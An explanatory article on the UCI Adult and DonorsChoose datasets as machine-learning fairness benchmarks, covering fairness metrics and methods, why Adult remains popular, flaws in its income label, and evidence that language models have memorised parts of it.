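# The UCI Adult and DonorsChoose datasets as fairness benchmarks, and whether benchmark tasks track real decisions

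## What does a fairness benchmark test, and what is in these two datasets?

Banks, courts, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who to lend to, release, hire or assist. These models learn from past records, and they may make more mistakes about one group of people than another, or select members of one group far more often. Since the late 2000s, computer scientists have proposed many methods for reducing these differences, and they usually compare the methods on the same few public datasets, known as benchmarks. The most popular is UCI Adult, a table of people from a 1994 US census survey, where the task is to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. DonorsChoose contains US teachers' crowdfunding requests, and the task is usually to predict which requests will go unfunded.

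A fairness benchmark measures how often a model's predictions match one column of a table and how much the model's behaviour differs between groups of rows. The predictions don't affect whether anyone in the table gets a loan, a job or a grant.

### The standard experiment

The experiment begins with a table in which each row describes one person or one project. The researcher picks a column with two possible values to be the label, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict, and treats one of the values as positive. The positive value can be a good or a bad outcome. On Adult it means a high income, and on DonorsChoose it usually means failing to get funded. The researcher then picks the sensitive attribute, the characteristic used to compare groups, such as sex, race or the poverty of a school. Different choices of column can turn one table into several tests. *Bias Begins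 with Data* (2025) introduces a collection of 44 fairness datasets and reports 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute.

Researchers then split the rows at random into a larger part for training and a smaller part for testing. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) trained on 75% of the rows of Adult and three other datasets and tested on the remaining 25%. They began with two ordinary models built for accuracy alone: logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability, and gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They then applied their own fairness method and three older ones, and plotted each resulting model's error rate on the test rows against its gap between groups. Their method lets the user set how large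 a gap to tolerate, so running it at tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1 produced a curve. The Pareto frontier on such a plot consists of the models that no other model can beat on error or gap without doing worse on the other measure. Their curve generally matched or beat the older methods, and on all four datasets the error rates varied much less than the gaps did.

A method can score well on a single random split by luck, so some researchers repeat the test on many splits. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (2026) reports averages over 200 random 70/30 splits of Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute and only age, type of employer and education as features. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses eleven features from Adult and compares white with non-white people. Two papers that report results on Adult may therefore use the same rows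 and label but different features and sensitive attributes.

The scores in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* are typical of such results. Boosted trees predicted 87.47% of cases correctly, with a gap of 9.46 percentage points between the shares of white and non-white people whom the model placed above $50,000. Logistic regression reached 85.43% with a gap of 9.15 points, and a fairness-adjusted version of it reduced the gap to 3.56 points while losing only 0.3 points of accuracy. Reducing the gap for boosted trees to 1.34 points lowered accuracy much more, to 79.50%. That is only 3.4 points better than a model that predicted a low income for everyone, which would have no gap and would be right 76.1% of the time because just 23.9% of the people earned more than $50,000.

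### Measuring the gap

Let Y stand for the label, Ŷ for the model's prediction and A for the group, and say that the model selects a person when Ŷ = 1. Demographic parity is the condition that the model selects each group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

This formula does not use the label, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to it on two grounds. First, a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages matched. Second, a model that predicted every label correctly would violate it if the groups had different base rates, meaning different shares of people with the positive label.

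Their alternative was to compare people who have the same label. Equal opportunity is the condition that recall is the same in each group, recall being the share of true positives that the model selects (also known as the true positive rate):

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

False positive rate parity is the matching condition for people with the negative label, whom the model selects by mistake:

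P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0)

Equalized odds requires both equalities. A perfectly accurate model meets all three conditions, which is a large part of their appeal. But they assume the recorded label is correct, so any error in it carries over into the measure of fairness.

Precision is the share of selected cases that are true positives. Some organisations can act on only a fixed number of cases, k, and for them the relevant figure is precision at k:

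precision at k = (true positives among the k highest-scored cases) / k

*donors-choose*, a worked project from the Data Science for Social Good programme, assumes that DonorsChoose can give extra support to 50 requests a month. It therefore judges models by their precision on the 50 requests they rank as most likely to fail. The models kept after a first round of selection scored between about 0.5 and 0.8, compared with about 0.3 for picking at random. Precision on the top 50 measures how useful the list is, but a fairness comparison needs a second measure. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, use the ratio of recall between groups, reasoning that when selection brings help, missing someone who needed it is the more serious mistake.

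An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose two groups have 100 people each. Group 1 contains 30 actual positives, and the model selects 30 people, 24 of them correctly. Group 2 contains 10 actual positives, and the model selects 10 people, 6 of them correctly.

| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference | Ratio, lower to higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30/100 = 30% | 10/100 = 10% | 20 points | 0.33 |
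| Recall | 24/30 = 80% | 6/10 = 60% | 20 points | 0.75 |
| Precision | 24/30 = 80% | 6/10 = 60% | 20 points | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 6/70 = 8.6% | 4/90 = 4.4% | 4.1 points | 0.52 |

The model's false positive rates are nearly equal between groups, differing by about 4 points, while each of the other three measures differs by 20 points. When the groups are compared by ratio instead, the selection rates are much further apart than the recalls. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, defines the demographic parity gap both as a difference and as a ratio. The ratio is similar to the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The model's selection-rate ratio of 0.33 is far below that threshold.

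If the model were perfect, it would select exactly the 30 true positives in Group 1 and the 10 in Group 2. The gaps in recall, precision and false positive rate would then be zero, but the gap in selection rates would still be 20 points.

Papers that use the same fairness measure can still compute the gap differently, so their figures can't be compared without checking the formulas. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) subtracts one group's selection rate from the other's, which gives 20 points in the example. Agarwal and colleagues take the largest distance between any group's rate and the overall rate. The overall rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%, so the same model has a gap of 10 points. For equalized odds, *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds the recall gap to the false positive gap, for a total of about 24 points.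 Agarwal and colleagues' formula gives 15 points, the distance between Group 2's recall of 60% and the overall recall of 75%.

### Where a fairness method steps in

Researchers usually sort fairness methods into three families by the stage at which they act, as *Where to Intervene?* (2026) still does. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training procedure, and post-processing changes the outputs of a trained model. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues tested one well-known method from each family on census data: learning fair representations, exponentiated gradient and group-specific thresholds.

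Learning fair representations is a pre-processing method from Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*. It replaces each person's record with a coarser description that reveals as little as possible about group membership. The description consists of probabilities of belonging to each of a number of "prototypes", which are artificial records placed among the real ones; the closer a person's record lies to a prototype, the higher the probability. Training shifts the prototypes about so as to minimise a weighted sum of three penalties:

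L = A_z · L_z + A_x · L_x + A_y · L_y

The penalty L_z adds up, over all prototypes, the difference between the two groups' average probabilities of belonging to each prototype. L_x is the error in reconstructing the original records from the prototypes, and L_y is the error in predicting the label. The researcher chooses the three weights A, which set how much each penalty counts. Zemel and colleagues imagined that an impartial party would produce the new descriptions and a firm would then train any classifier it liked on them. On Adult, the largest remaining difference between women and men on any prototype was 0.0027.

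Exponentiated gradient, the in-processing method of Agarwal and colleagues, leaves the data alone and trains the same kind of model over and over with changing costs. It looks for the model, or mixture of models, that minimises

error + Σ λ_j · (gap_j − tolerance_j)

while the penalty weights λ_j rise wherever a gap exceeds its tolerance. Each round trains a classifier under the current costs, measures its gaps and updates the weights, which grow exponentially with the accumulated violations (hence the name). *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) likens the updating step to the work of an auditor. For demographic parity between two groups, the effect is to make a positive prediction cheaper for the group that the model selects too rarely and dearer for the other. The procedure stops when neither a better classifier nor a different set of penalties would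 change the total by more than a small amount.

Fairlearn produces a set of classifiers and a rule for drawing one at random for each prediction, so the same person could in principle get a different answer on a different draw. Each prediction is a yes or no without a score, which makes it a poor fit for an organisation that wants the k most urgent cases. Lamba and colleagues left Fairlearn out of their comparison for this reason.

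Group-specific thresholds are the simplest of the three methods to picture. After a model has scored each person, a post-processing step selects everyone whose score exceeds the threshold for their group. Hardt and colleagues showed that one fixed threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity, using the pair that gives both groups the same recall with the fewest errors. Equalized odds is harder because each threshold determines both a group's recall and its false positive rate, and there may be no pair that makes both rates equal across groups, short of selecting nobody or everybody. Hardt and colleagues solve this by selecting people at random, with a set probability, when their scores fall between a lower and an upper threshold.

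Whoever applies the cut-offs must know each person's group at the time of prediction, which Agarwal and colleagues consider a drawback of the method. Exponentiated gradient needs that information only during training.

Lamba and colleagues adapted the thresholds to a fixed number of places, which the invented example can illustrate. The model selected 40 people, 30 of them correctly, so its precision at 40 was 75% if those people had the 40 highest scores. Suppose we raise the cut-off in Group 1 until four people drop out, three of them true positives, and lower it in Group 2 until four people come in, one of them a true positive. Group 1 then has 26 people selected, 21 of them correctly, and Group 2 has 14 selected, 7 of them correctly. Recall is now 70% in both groups, so equal opportunity holds, but precision at 40 falls to 70%. The difference in selection rates shrinks from 20 points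 to 12, while the difference in precision grows from 20 points to about 31, because the extra places in Group 2 went mostly to people without the positive label.

In practice, Lamba and colleagues carry forward the number of places for each group, 26 and 14 in this case, instead of the cut-offs. Scores drift over time, so the total number of places would drift too if the cut-offs were fixed.

### A row of Adult

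The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page describes a table of 48,842 people, with 14 attributes and an income label for each. Six attributes are numbers: age, years of education on a coded scale, capital gains, capital losses, hours worked per week, and a survey weight called "fnlwgt". The other eight are categories: type of employer, highest education, marital status, occupation, relationship within the household, race, sex and native country. A row might describe a married, white, 41-year-old man, born in the United States, who finished high school, does craft or repair work for a private employer, works 45 hours a week, has no capital gains or losses, and earns $50,000 or less. The row doesn't include his employer's name, his address, or anything that happened to him afterwards.

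Le Quy and colleagues counted 32,650 men and 16,192 women in the table. They found that 3,620 rows lack a value, mostly for occupation or type of employer. Many researchers delete these rows, leaving 45,222. Of those, 38,903 describe white people and 6,319 describe everyone else. Researchers commonly merge the latter into one "non-white" group because the separate groups are small. Deleting the incomplete rows also raises the base rate slightly. About 24.8% of the complete rows have the positive label, compared with 23.9% in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, which starts from the full table.

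Other adjustments are routine. Le Quy and colleagues discard the survey weight, following earlier work, and *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* also drops the education category because the coded scale repeats it. The usual task is to predict whether a person's annual income exceeds $50,000, with sex or race as the sensitive attribute. Papers occasionally change this task. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), for example, sorts people into three classes by income and education.

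### The tables of DonorsChoose

DonorsChoose, a US non-profit founded in 2000, lets public school teachers ask strangers to pay for classroom supplies. For example, one elementary school teacher in New York City asked for $305 for coloured markers and art books. A request, or "project", stays open for four months and receives nothing if it hasn't reached its target by then.

The data come as several tables that share a project number. DSSG's *Class Project Details*, the brief for a student assignment, lists the fields of the version from a 2014 data science competition, which has four tables:

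- The projects table has one row per request. It holds the price, the subject, the grade level, the number of students the project would reach and the date of posting, along with details of the school (location, district, charter status, poverty level) and of the teacher (an identifying number, a title such as Mr or Mrs, membership of programmes such as Teach for America).
- The essays table holds the title and the text in which the teacher makes the case.
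- The resources table has one row per item requested, with its price, quantity and vendor.
- The donations table has one row per gift, with the amount, the time, the means of payment and the donor's location.

The DonorsChoose data has no separate tables for schools or teachers, but their ID numbers stay the same across projects, so a researcher can trace how a teacher's earlier requests fared. A school's poverty level is based on the share of its pupils who qualify for free or reduced-price lunch: 65% or more is "highest", 40–64% is "high", 10–39% is "moderate" and under 10% is "low". It describes the school and doesn't directly measure the poverty of the teacher or any one child.

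The DonorsChoose collection is far larger than Adult. The latest release (DonorsChoose, 2025) covers every project posted between September 2002 and June 2019. It contains 2,149,817 projects, 11,377,479 donations and 13,291,370 requested items, or roughly five donations and six items per project. Researchers must apply for access to the long text fields, such as the statement of need.

Turning these tables into a benchmark takes more work and judgement than downloading Adult. A model needs one row per project, so researchers have to decide how to summarise the donations, the items and the history of each school and teacher. The donations table needs particular care because DSSG computes the label from it, by adding up what each project received in its four months and comparing the sum with the target. A feature that included any of those donations would leak the label. Researchers therefore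 split the data by date, training on older projects and testing on newer ones, whereas experiments on Adult use a random split.

Lamba and colleagues built 319 features for 210,310 DonorsChoose projects from 2010 to 2014. They used the usual task of predicting, when a project is posted, whether it will fail to reach full funding within four months. In their data, 24% of projects failed. They assumed a hypothetical programme that could help 1,000 projects in a two-month window, so they measured precision at 1,000. They also compared recall between projects grouped by the school's poverty level.

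## Why do researchers keep using the same public datasets?

### How Adult became the standard

Adult was originally used to test accuracy and had no connection to fairness. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker, who worked on data mining at the computer company Silicon Graphics, donated it in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a free public collection of datasets. The repository had opened in 1987, when machine-learning researchers were only starting to compare methods on shared data. The dataset's original notes, preserved in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, list a 1996 paper by Kohavi on improving the accuracy of a simple type of classifier.

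The earliest fairness paper using Adult that Ding and colleagues could find was published by Toon Calders and co-authors in 2009, thirteen years after the dataset's release. Dino Pedreschi and co-authors had earlier used German Credit, a UCI table of 1,000 loans from a bank in southern Germany, but it never became as popular. Adult was much larger and had columns for sex and race, which Ding and colleagues say contributed to the choice. Zemel and colleagues' 2013 paper on fair representations popularised Adult. Their method became a standard baseline, so researchers who wanted to compare a new method with it had a reason to use the same table.

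Software made it easier to keep using the same datasets. Fairlearn and IBM's open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360 both include Adult as one of a few standard examples, and a single Fairlearn function downloads the whole table.

By 2021, Adult was the second most popular of more than 500 datasets in the UCI repository, and Ding and colleagues found over 300 fairness papers that had used it. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) made a narrower but more systematic count, covering the 558 fairness articles they found in seven major conferences and more than twenty workshops from 2014 to June 2021. Adult appeared in 118 of them, or about one in five. COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants in Florida that the news organisation ProPublica compiled to investigate a risk-scoring tool, appeared in 81, and German Credit appeared in 35. Of the 226 datasets that Fabris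 and colleagues documented, over 100 appeared in a single article and only nine in ten or more.

A later review of fairness research in software engineering, *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), also found more uses of Adult than of COMPAS, 48 to 30. Researchers were still choosing Adult in 2026. *FairRF* (2026) used it to test a search for models that balance accuracy with fairness. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) used it to test a classifier that declines to predict when the data for a subgroup support neither answer. *Where to Intervene?* (July 2026) used it to compare fairness methods on artificial data generated with privacy protection.

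### Why researchers choose it

Fabris and colleagues criticize all three of the most popular datasets but credit them with some merits. The records come from human processes, they include sensitive attributes, and the groups have different base rates. A fairness method needs all three properties to have something to correct. Using a well-known dataset also reassures readers that the researcher didn't invent data to suit the method.

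Adult also suits existing fairness methods. *Where to Intervene?* explains that most fairness definitions and methods were developed for a binary label and a binary sensitive attribute, and that AI Fairness 360 supports this format directly. Adult's income label and sex column are both binary. A dataset with five outcomes and a dozen overlapping groups might be closer to a real problem, but many of the methods a researcher wants to compare would need changes to run on it.

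Researchers also reuse public datasets because they are easy to get. Adult's licence lets anyone share and adapt the data for any purpose if they credit the source. A doctoral student can download it and reproduce an older method's results the same afternoon, with no contract or fee. Reuse also helps readers compare methods. If every new paper used a new dataset, they would struggle to tell whether a better result came from the method or from an easier problem.

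Adult also has the advantage of coming from a high-quality survey. The US Census Bureau designed the sample to represent the population, and trained, paid interviewers collected the answers from people who had agreed to take part. Fabris and colleagues could match every column except the survey weight to the bureau's documentation. The data still have some noise. For example, the bureau capped recorded capital gains at $99,999 so that nobody could identify the people with the largest gains. But many machine-learning datasets were collected with much less care. Ding and colleagues contrast census data with collections that researchers put together ad hoc, sometimes without the consent of the people in them.

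Confidentiality is the hardest obstacle to using other data. Lamba and colleagues worked on three problems with public agencies: finding people in Johnson County, Kansas, who might benefit from mental health outreach and were at risk of returning to jail; choosing which apartment buildings to inspect in San Jose, California; and identifying pupils likely to leave school in El Salvador. The agencies' records included diagnoses, arrests and family circumstances, and data use agreements prevented the researchers from publishing them, so nobody outside the project could rerun the experiments. Lamba and colleagues added DonorsChoose as a fourth problem so that others could replicate at least part of the work. They treated it like an applied project, although they had no partnership with DonorsChoose to deploy the model.

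Fabris and colleagues point out that the public COMPAS dataset includes obvious identifiers alongside race and criminal history, which makes it trivial to work out who the defendants are. An agency that refuses to release such a table may be protecting the people whom fairness research is meant to help. When agencies withhold data, researchers are left with what someone was willing and able to publish, which is a poor sample of the decisions organisations make.

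### What the habit costs

Researchers developing a method usually try several versions and keep the one that works best. When hundreds of them do this with the same dataset, some of the gains they publish will come from peculiarities of that dataset. Repeating the experiment on new random splits only partly guards against this, because every split draws on the same people. The gains can also be small. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested a new pre-processing method on ten widely used benchmark tasks and reports that it reduced bias by just over three percentage points more than the best existing methods. That improvement may well be real, but checking it requires trying the method on datasets that played no part in its design.

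Researchers also inherit decisions about how to clean the data. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the version of Adult in AI Fairness 360, which drops every row with a missing value, and gives reproducibility as the reason. Using a shared version does make results easier to compare, but the dropped rows aren't a random sample. The base rates given earlier imply that only about 13% of the people in those rows earned more than $50,000. Anyone who uses the cleaned version therefore excludes a relatively poor group, perhaps without knowing it.

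Packages and papers also clean the table differently, so "Adult" can mean several datasets. *Where to Intervene?* reports 47,621 rows, which matches neither the full table nor the subset without missing values. The copy in fairml, an R package, has 30,162 rows, partly because it omits those that the UCI Machine Learning Repository set aside for testing. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found that papers often don't document such choices and frequently leave out minority groups, which makes the findings harder to reproduce.

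German Credit is the clearest case of an inherited mistake. The table combines sex and marital status in one column, and its original documentation implied that each code referred to either men or women. But one code covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced, so nobody can recover applicants' sex from the column. A corrected version and an explanatory report appeared in 2019. Fabris and colleagues found many later papers, some from 2021, that still extracted "sex" from the old column to measure fairness and reported gaps between men and women that the data could not show.

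The popular datasets also cover a small part of the world. Nearly 60% of the 44 datasets in *Bias Begins with Data* come from the United States, even though the collection was meant to be diverse. The categories are American too. Adult's race column has a single "Asian-Pac-Islander" group, which was already out of date when most fairness researchers began using it. Testing a method only on such data gives little reason to expect that it will work as well in India or Brazil, though it might. Ding and colleagues found that the effects of fairness methods varied greatly even between US states.

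### Have language models memorised Adult?

Wide circulation also creates a problem when researchers test large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models have learned from a huge amount of internet text, which may have included the Adult table and its answers, whereas a logistic regression starts with no knowledge of the people in the test set. To test a language model on Adult, researchers can write out a row as text ("Age = 30, WorkClass = Private", and so on), show the model a few completed examples and ask it to fill in the income. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) uses Adult in this newer line of work to study whether language models can reduce bias, with sex and race as the sensitive attributes.

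In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old, had memorised the Adult dataset. They gave each model the opening rows of the file and asked it to continue word for word. Both could, as could four of the five open models they tried. But when they started from a random place in the file, none of the models showed evidence of having memorised the next row. One likely explanation is that programmers often print the first few rows of a table in the notebooks they publish online, so the models saw those rows many times. This is evidence that the models had memorised part of Adult, but they may or may not have memorised the rest, because a model may retain text that a given prompt doesn't draw out.

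GPT-3.5 had also learned what a typical row looks like. In a companion paper with the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), the researchers had it generate new rows of Adult. None was an exact copy, but on average a generated row matched its closest real row on 13.3 of 15 values. Real rows are almost as similar to each other, matching their nearest neighbour on 12.7 values on average, so the close match does not by itself indicate copying.

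Bordt and colleagues tested whether memorisation raised the scores by presenting the same prediction problem in four formats. The first kept the original data and named their source. The second slightly changed digits that didn't matter to the answer. The third reworded the column names and values and omitted the dataset's name. The fourth replaced the names with labels such as X1 and rescaled the numbers, which hid the meaning of the columns. For comparison, they ran the same test on ACS Income, a newer census table that Ding and colleagues had designed to resemble Adult. They used data from 2022, which weren't online when the original GPT-4 was trained.

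| Format | Adult: GPT-3.5 | Adult: GPT-4 | ACS Income: GPT-3.5 | ACS Income: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 81% | 78% | 78% |
| Digits changed | 78% | 81% | 77% | 78% |
| Reworded | 75% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| Names removed | 70% | 63% | 59% | 57% |

Rewording lowered the models' accuracy by two or three points on Adult and one point on ACS Income. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so this is weak evidence that memorisation inflated the Adult scores. The drop was much larger on a table of *Titanic* passengers, where GPT-4 fell from 96% to 80%. The average drop across the five memorised datasets was six points, but that overstates the drop on Adult.

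The language models weren't especially good at the task. Logistic regression trained on Adult reached 86% accuracy. With the names removed, both language models scored below 76%, the accuracy of predicting a low income for everyone. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on general knowledge, such as what the columns mean, which would also help them on a new table.

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, used more sensitive, multiple-choice tests. In one, they hid about a fifth of the values in a row and asked the model to choose the right ones from five options. In the other, they showed it five complete rows and asked which one was real. They found nothing when they tried word-for-word tests on Adult with six models, but with multiple choice they detected prior knowledge of Adult in all six models in their main results.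 Those models were openly available and came from three developers.

However, Silvestri and colleagues set a low standard of proof, counting a model as "contaminated" if it did significantly better than random guessing on the real table. A model that had never seen Adult might beat random guessing by common sense, for example by choosing "Husband" as the household relationship of a married man. The test found no contamination on four other public datasets, so it doesn't flag every well-known table, but some of those tables may offer fewer such clues. Silvestri and colleagues didn't measure how much prior knowledge raises a model's score. They argue that contamination is a problem even if it doesn't change the score, because a benchmark result is only meaningful if the model hasn't seen the answers.

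*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers on language models for tables, including one that tests on Adult, and found that none had checked whether the models had seen the test data during training. A high score on Adult should therefore count for less from a language model than from a model trained from scratch. Whether memorisation also changes the gap between groups is unknown, because Bordt and colleagues measured only accuracy. Neither they nor Silvestri and colleagues tested DonorsChoose, whose 2014 version has been on the data science site Kaggle for years.

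### The replacement

Fairlearn helped to spread Adult but now directs its users elsewhere. Its *Adult Census Dataset* page presents the tables that Ding and colleagues built and describes them as meant to replace the UCI version. The page is in the user guide's section on datasets with "fairness-related concerns".

The guide's main example is ACSIncome, which comes from the American Community Survey, a larger census survey that people in the United States must answer by law. Fairlearn's *ACSIncome* page lists three advantages over Adult: the dataset has 1,664,500 rows, about 34 times as many; its data date from 2018; and it records income in dollars, so researchers can set any income threshold.

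These changes deal with Adult's age and its fixed threshold, but ACSIncome is still an American table about income. It may also end up in language models' training data, since Fairlearn's contributors uploaded the 2018 data to OpenML, a public repository that *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* names as a likely source of such data. So far, some researchers have added ACSIncome without dropping Adult. *Where to Intervene?*, for example, tests its methods on both.

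## What does Adult's income label record, and what decision could it stand for?

### Tracing the table to its survey

Nobody had documented exactly where Adult's rows came from until Ding and colleagues traced them in 2021. The original notes give the source only as the "1994 Census database", and the US Census Bureau publishes several kinds of data. The documentation for Census-Income (KDD), a related table that Ronny Kohavi also helped create, led Ding and colleagues to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the government uses to estimate unemployment. The bureau collects extra information once a year in the survey's Annual Social and Economic Supplement, and the 1994 supplement looked like the probable source.

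Ding and colleagues rebuilt Adult one column at a time. The supplement had more than 400 candidate variables, and Adult's notes didn't give the survey's names for its columns. For each of Adult's 15 columns (the 14 attributes and the income label), they searched the survey for variables that might correspond and worked out how its codes translated into Adult's. They accepted a variable only if every row of Adult had an exact match in the partly rebuilt table on that variable and all those already accepted.

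Each added column makes this test harder to pass. Many people in a large survey share an age and sex, but far fewer also share an occupation, marital status, number of working hours and capital gain. If the source had been wrong, some rows would soon have had no match.

Thirteen of the 15 columns matched. In the native country column, a few rows matched only after Ding and colleagues recoded Russia and Guyana as "unknown". For the survey weight, they found a variable with a similar distribution but no exact match. Adult's creators had used that weight to choose which records to keep, so the reconstruction includes slightly more rows, 49,531 against Adult's 48,842. It also restores each person's income in dollars, which Adult leaves out.

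### Whose income is it?

Most papers describe the label as a person's annual income, but it is less clear which measure of income it uses. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, Barry Becker kept records of people who were over 16, worked more than zero hours a week, had a survey weight above 1 and had an "AGI" (adjusted gross income, a figure used in US tax returns) above $100. The repository's page for a related table, *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), says that table's label came from "total person income", whereas Adult's came from adjusted gross income, and warns that the two may behave differently.

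IPUMS CPS, which distributes the survey's data, defines adjusted gross income as income from all taxable sources before tax, minus items such as alimony and certain retirement contributions, so it isn't the same as pay. The Census Bureau estimated this figure instead of having interviewers ask for it. It used a model that simulates people's tax returns from their survey answers and outside information such as tax statistics.

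Adult's label may also misstate the incomes of married people. The IPUMS CPS variable *UH_AGI_A1*, which covers adjusted gross income from 1992 to 2010, gives each person the value for the head of their tax filing unit. Spouses who file a joint return belong to the same unit, so both could have the couple's combined income. If Adult's creators used this variable, some people labelled "above $50,000" earned much less than that themselves. Ding and colleagues describe the label as individual income, so its source remains uncertain. Adult includes some people from the same household but doesn't link their rows, so it is hard to check this by comparing spouses.

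The income label is also subject to ordinary survey error. Fabris and colleagues note that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys, which worried the Census Bureau. Someone whose income was a little over $50,000 could therefore be labeled as having $50,000 or less.

### What $50,000 meant in 1994

To get the positive label, a person needed an income above $50,000, almost twice the 1994 median, which Ding and colleagues put at $26,000. They found that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. In Adult itself, 76% of rows are at or below the threshold, so the percentiles seem to describe people like those in the dataset, who all had some work and income, and not the whole adult population.

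A threshold this high makes it easy to predict women's labels. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, reports that 10.9% of the women in Adult (about 1,765 of 16,192) have incomes above $50,000, compared with 30.4% of the men. A model that predicted "below" for every woman would be right for 89.1% of them, using only their sex.

Ding and colleagues trained a standard logistic regression on Adult that was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. The table below compares these accuracies with those of a model that always predicts "below". The men's accuracy follows from the other figures, and the last column gives the share of the always-"below" model's errors that logistic regression eliminates.

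| Group | Always predicting "below" | Logistic regression | Errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76.1% | 85% | about 37% |
| Men | 69.6% | about 81% | about 38% |
| Women | 89.1% | 92.7% | about 33% |
| Black people | about 88% | 91.4% | about 28% |

Logistic regression is more accurate for women than for men, but only because so few women are above the threshold. Relative to the simple model, it improves less for women than for men, and less still for Black people. (Fabris and colleagues report that always predicting "below" would be right for 93% of Black people. But then logistic regression would be doing worse than a constant guess, so 88% is more plausible.)

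Models trained on Adult can have higher accuracy for Black people but higher recall for white people. When Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on their reconstruction, the model identified 58.0% of the white people with incomes above $50,000 but only 46.5% of the Black people with incomes above it. A researcher who compared accuracy alone might conclude that models trained on Adult favour Black people. Ding and colleagues point out that the accuracy gap is unusual, since machine-learning models are often less accurate for historically disadvantaged groups.

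The high threshold also leaves few positive cases for measuring recall. About 9.6% of the people in Adult are Black, or roughly 4,700, and about 560 of them have incomes above $50,000. If a researcher sets aside a quarter of the table for testing, only about 140 of those 560 are available to estimate recall for Black people. With recall near 50%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so a fairness method could appear to narrow or widen the recall gap by several points by chance. Researchers can also change the threshold, and Ding and colleagues found that the results of fairness methods depend heavily on it.

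### Who would be deciding what?

The people in Adult answered a survey, and nobody accepted or refused them for anything. Fabris and colleagues call the income task "contrived" and doubt it has much social use. They conclude that Adult's creators wanted socially relevant data for comparing algorithms and had no particular application in mind.

Researchers who want the label to represent a decision therefore have to imagine a decision-maker, usually a lender, an employer or a public agency.

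| Imagined decision | Who makes it | Prediction that favours the person | What Adult lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting a loan | A lender | Above $50,000 | The application, the amount, existing debts, payment history, repayment |
| Hiring someone or raising their pay | An employer | Above $50,000 | The vacancy, the other applicants, skills, experience, job performance |
| Helping low earners | A public agency | $50,000 or less | Number of dependants, savings, housing costs, help already received |

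*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) explicitly interprets a prediction above $50,000 on Adult as an accepted loan and a lower one as a rejection. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) group Adult with four credit datasets and also treat a prediction of low income as an adverse credit decision. They study recourse, the changes a rejected applicant would need to make for the model to accept them, and ask whether these changes are larger for disadvantaged groups.

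That question makes sense for a real lender, but on Adult, recourse means coming to resemble someone with a high income, perhaps by working longer hours or getting another degree. A lender can ask applicants for proof of income, and someone who earns $40,000 may be able to repay a small loan.

Adult also has a wider gap between groups than the four credit datasets in Cavus and Yardimci's results. Before any fairness adjustment, their logistic regression selected women in Adult at 32% of the rate for men. On each credit dataset, it selected the disadvantaged group at 57% or more of the advantaged group's rate. Counting Adult as a credit dataset could therefore make the gaps that credit models produce look larger than they are.

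*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) more modestly treats income prediction as one stage of the credit process, which may help a lender judge whether an applicant can afford repayments, and uses separate datasets for creditworthiness and loan approval. This role for income prediction is easier to defend because income is relevant to lending. But predicted income is only one input to the lender's decision, and a fairness gap in that input may grow or shrink by the time the lender decides.

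*Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a simulation of the long-term effects of lending, illustrates how much a researcher has to add to get from Adult to a loan. A logistic regression first estimates each person's probability of being above $50,000 from age, education, working hours, and capital gains and losses. The simulation converts this probability into wealth:

wealth in thousands of dollars = 10 + 190 × probability

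Anyone with a probability of at least 0.5 counts as creditworthy. A person at 0.5 starts with $105,000 and is creditworthy, while someone at 0.49 starts with $103,100 and isn't. The simulation draws loan sizes at random, averaging about $30,000, and another random draw determines whether each borrower repays. These are legitimate ways to build a simulation, but the loans and repayments come from the researchers' assumptions, not from anything people in the survey did.

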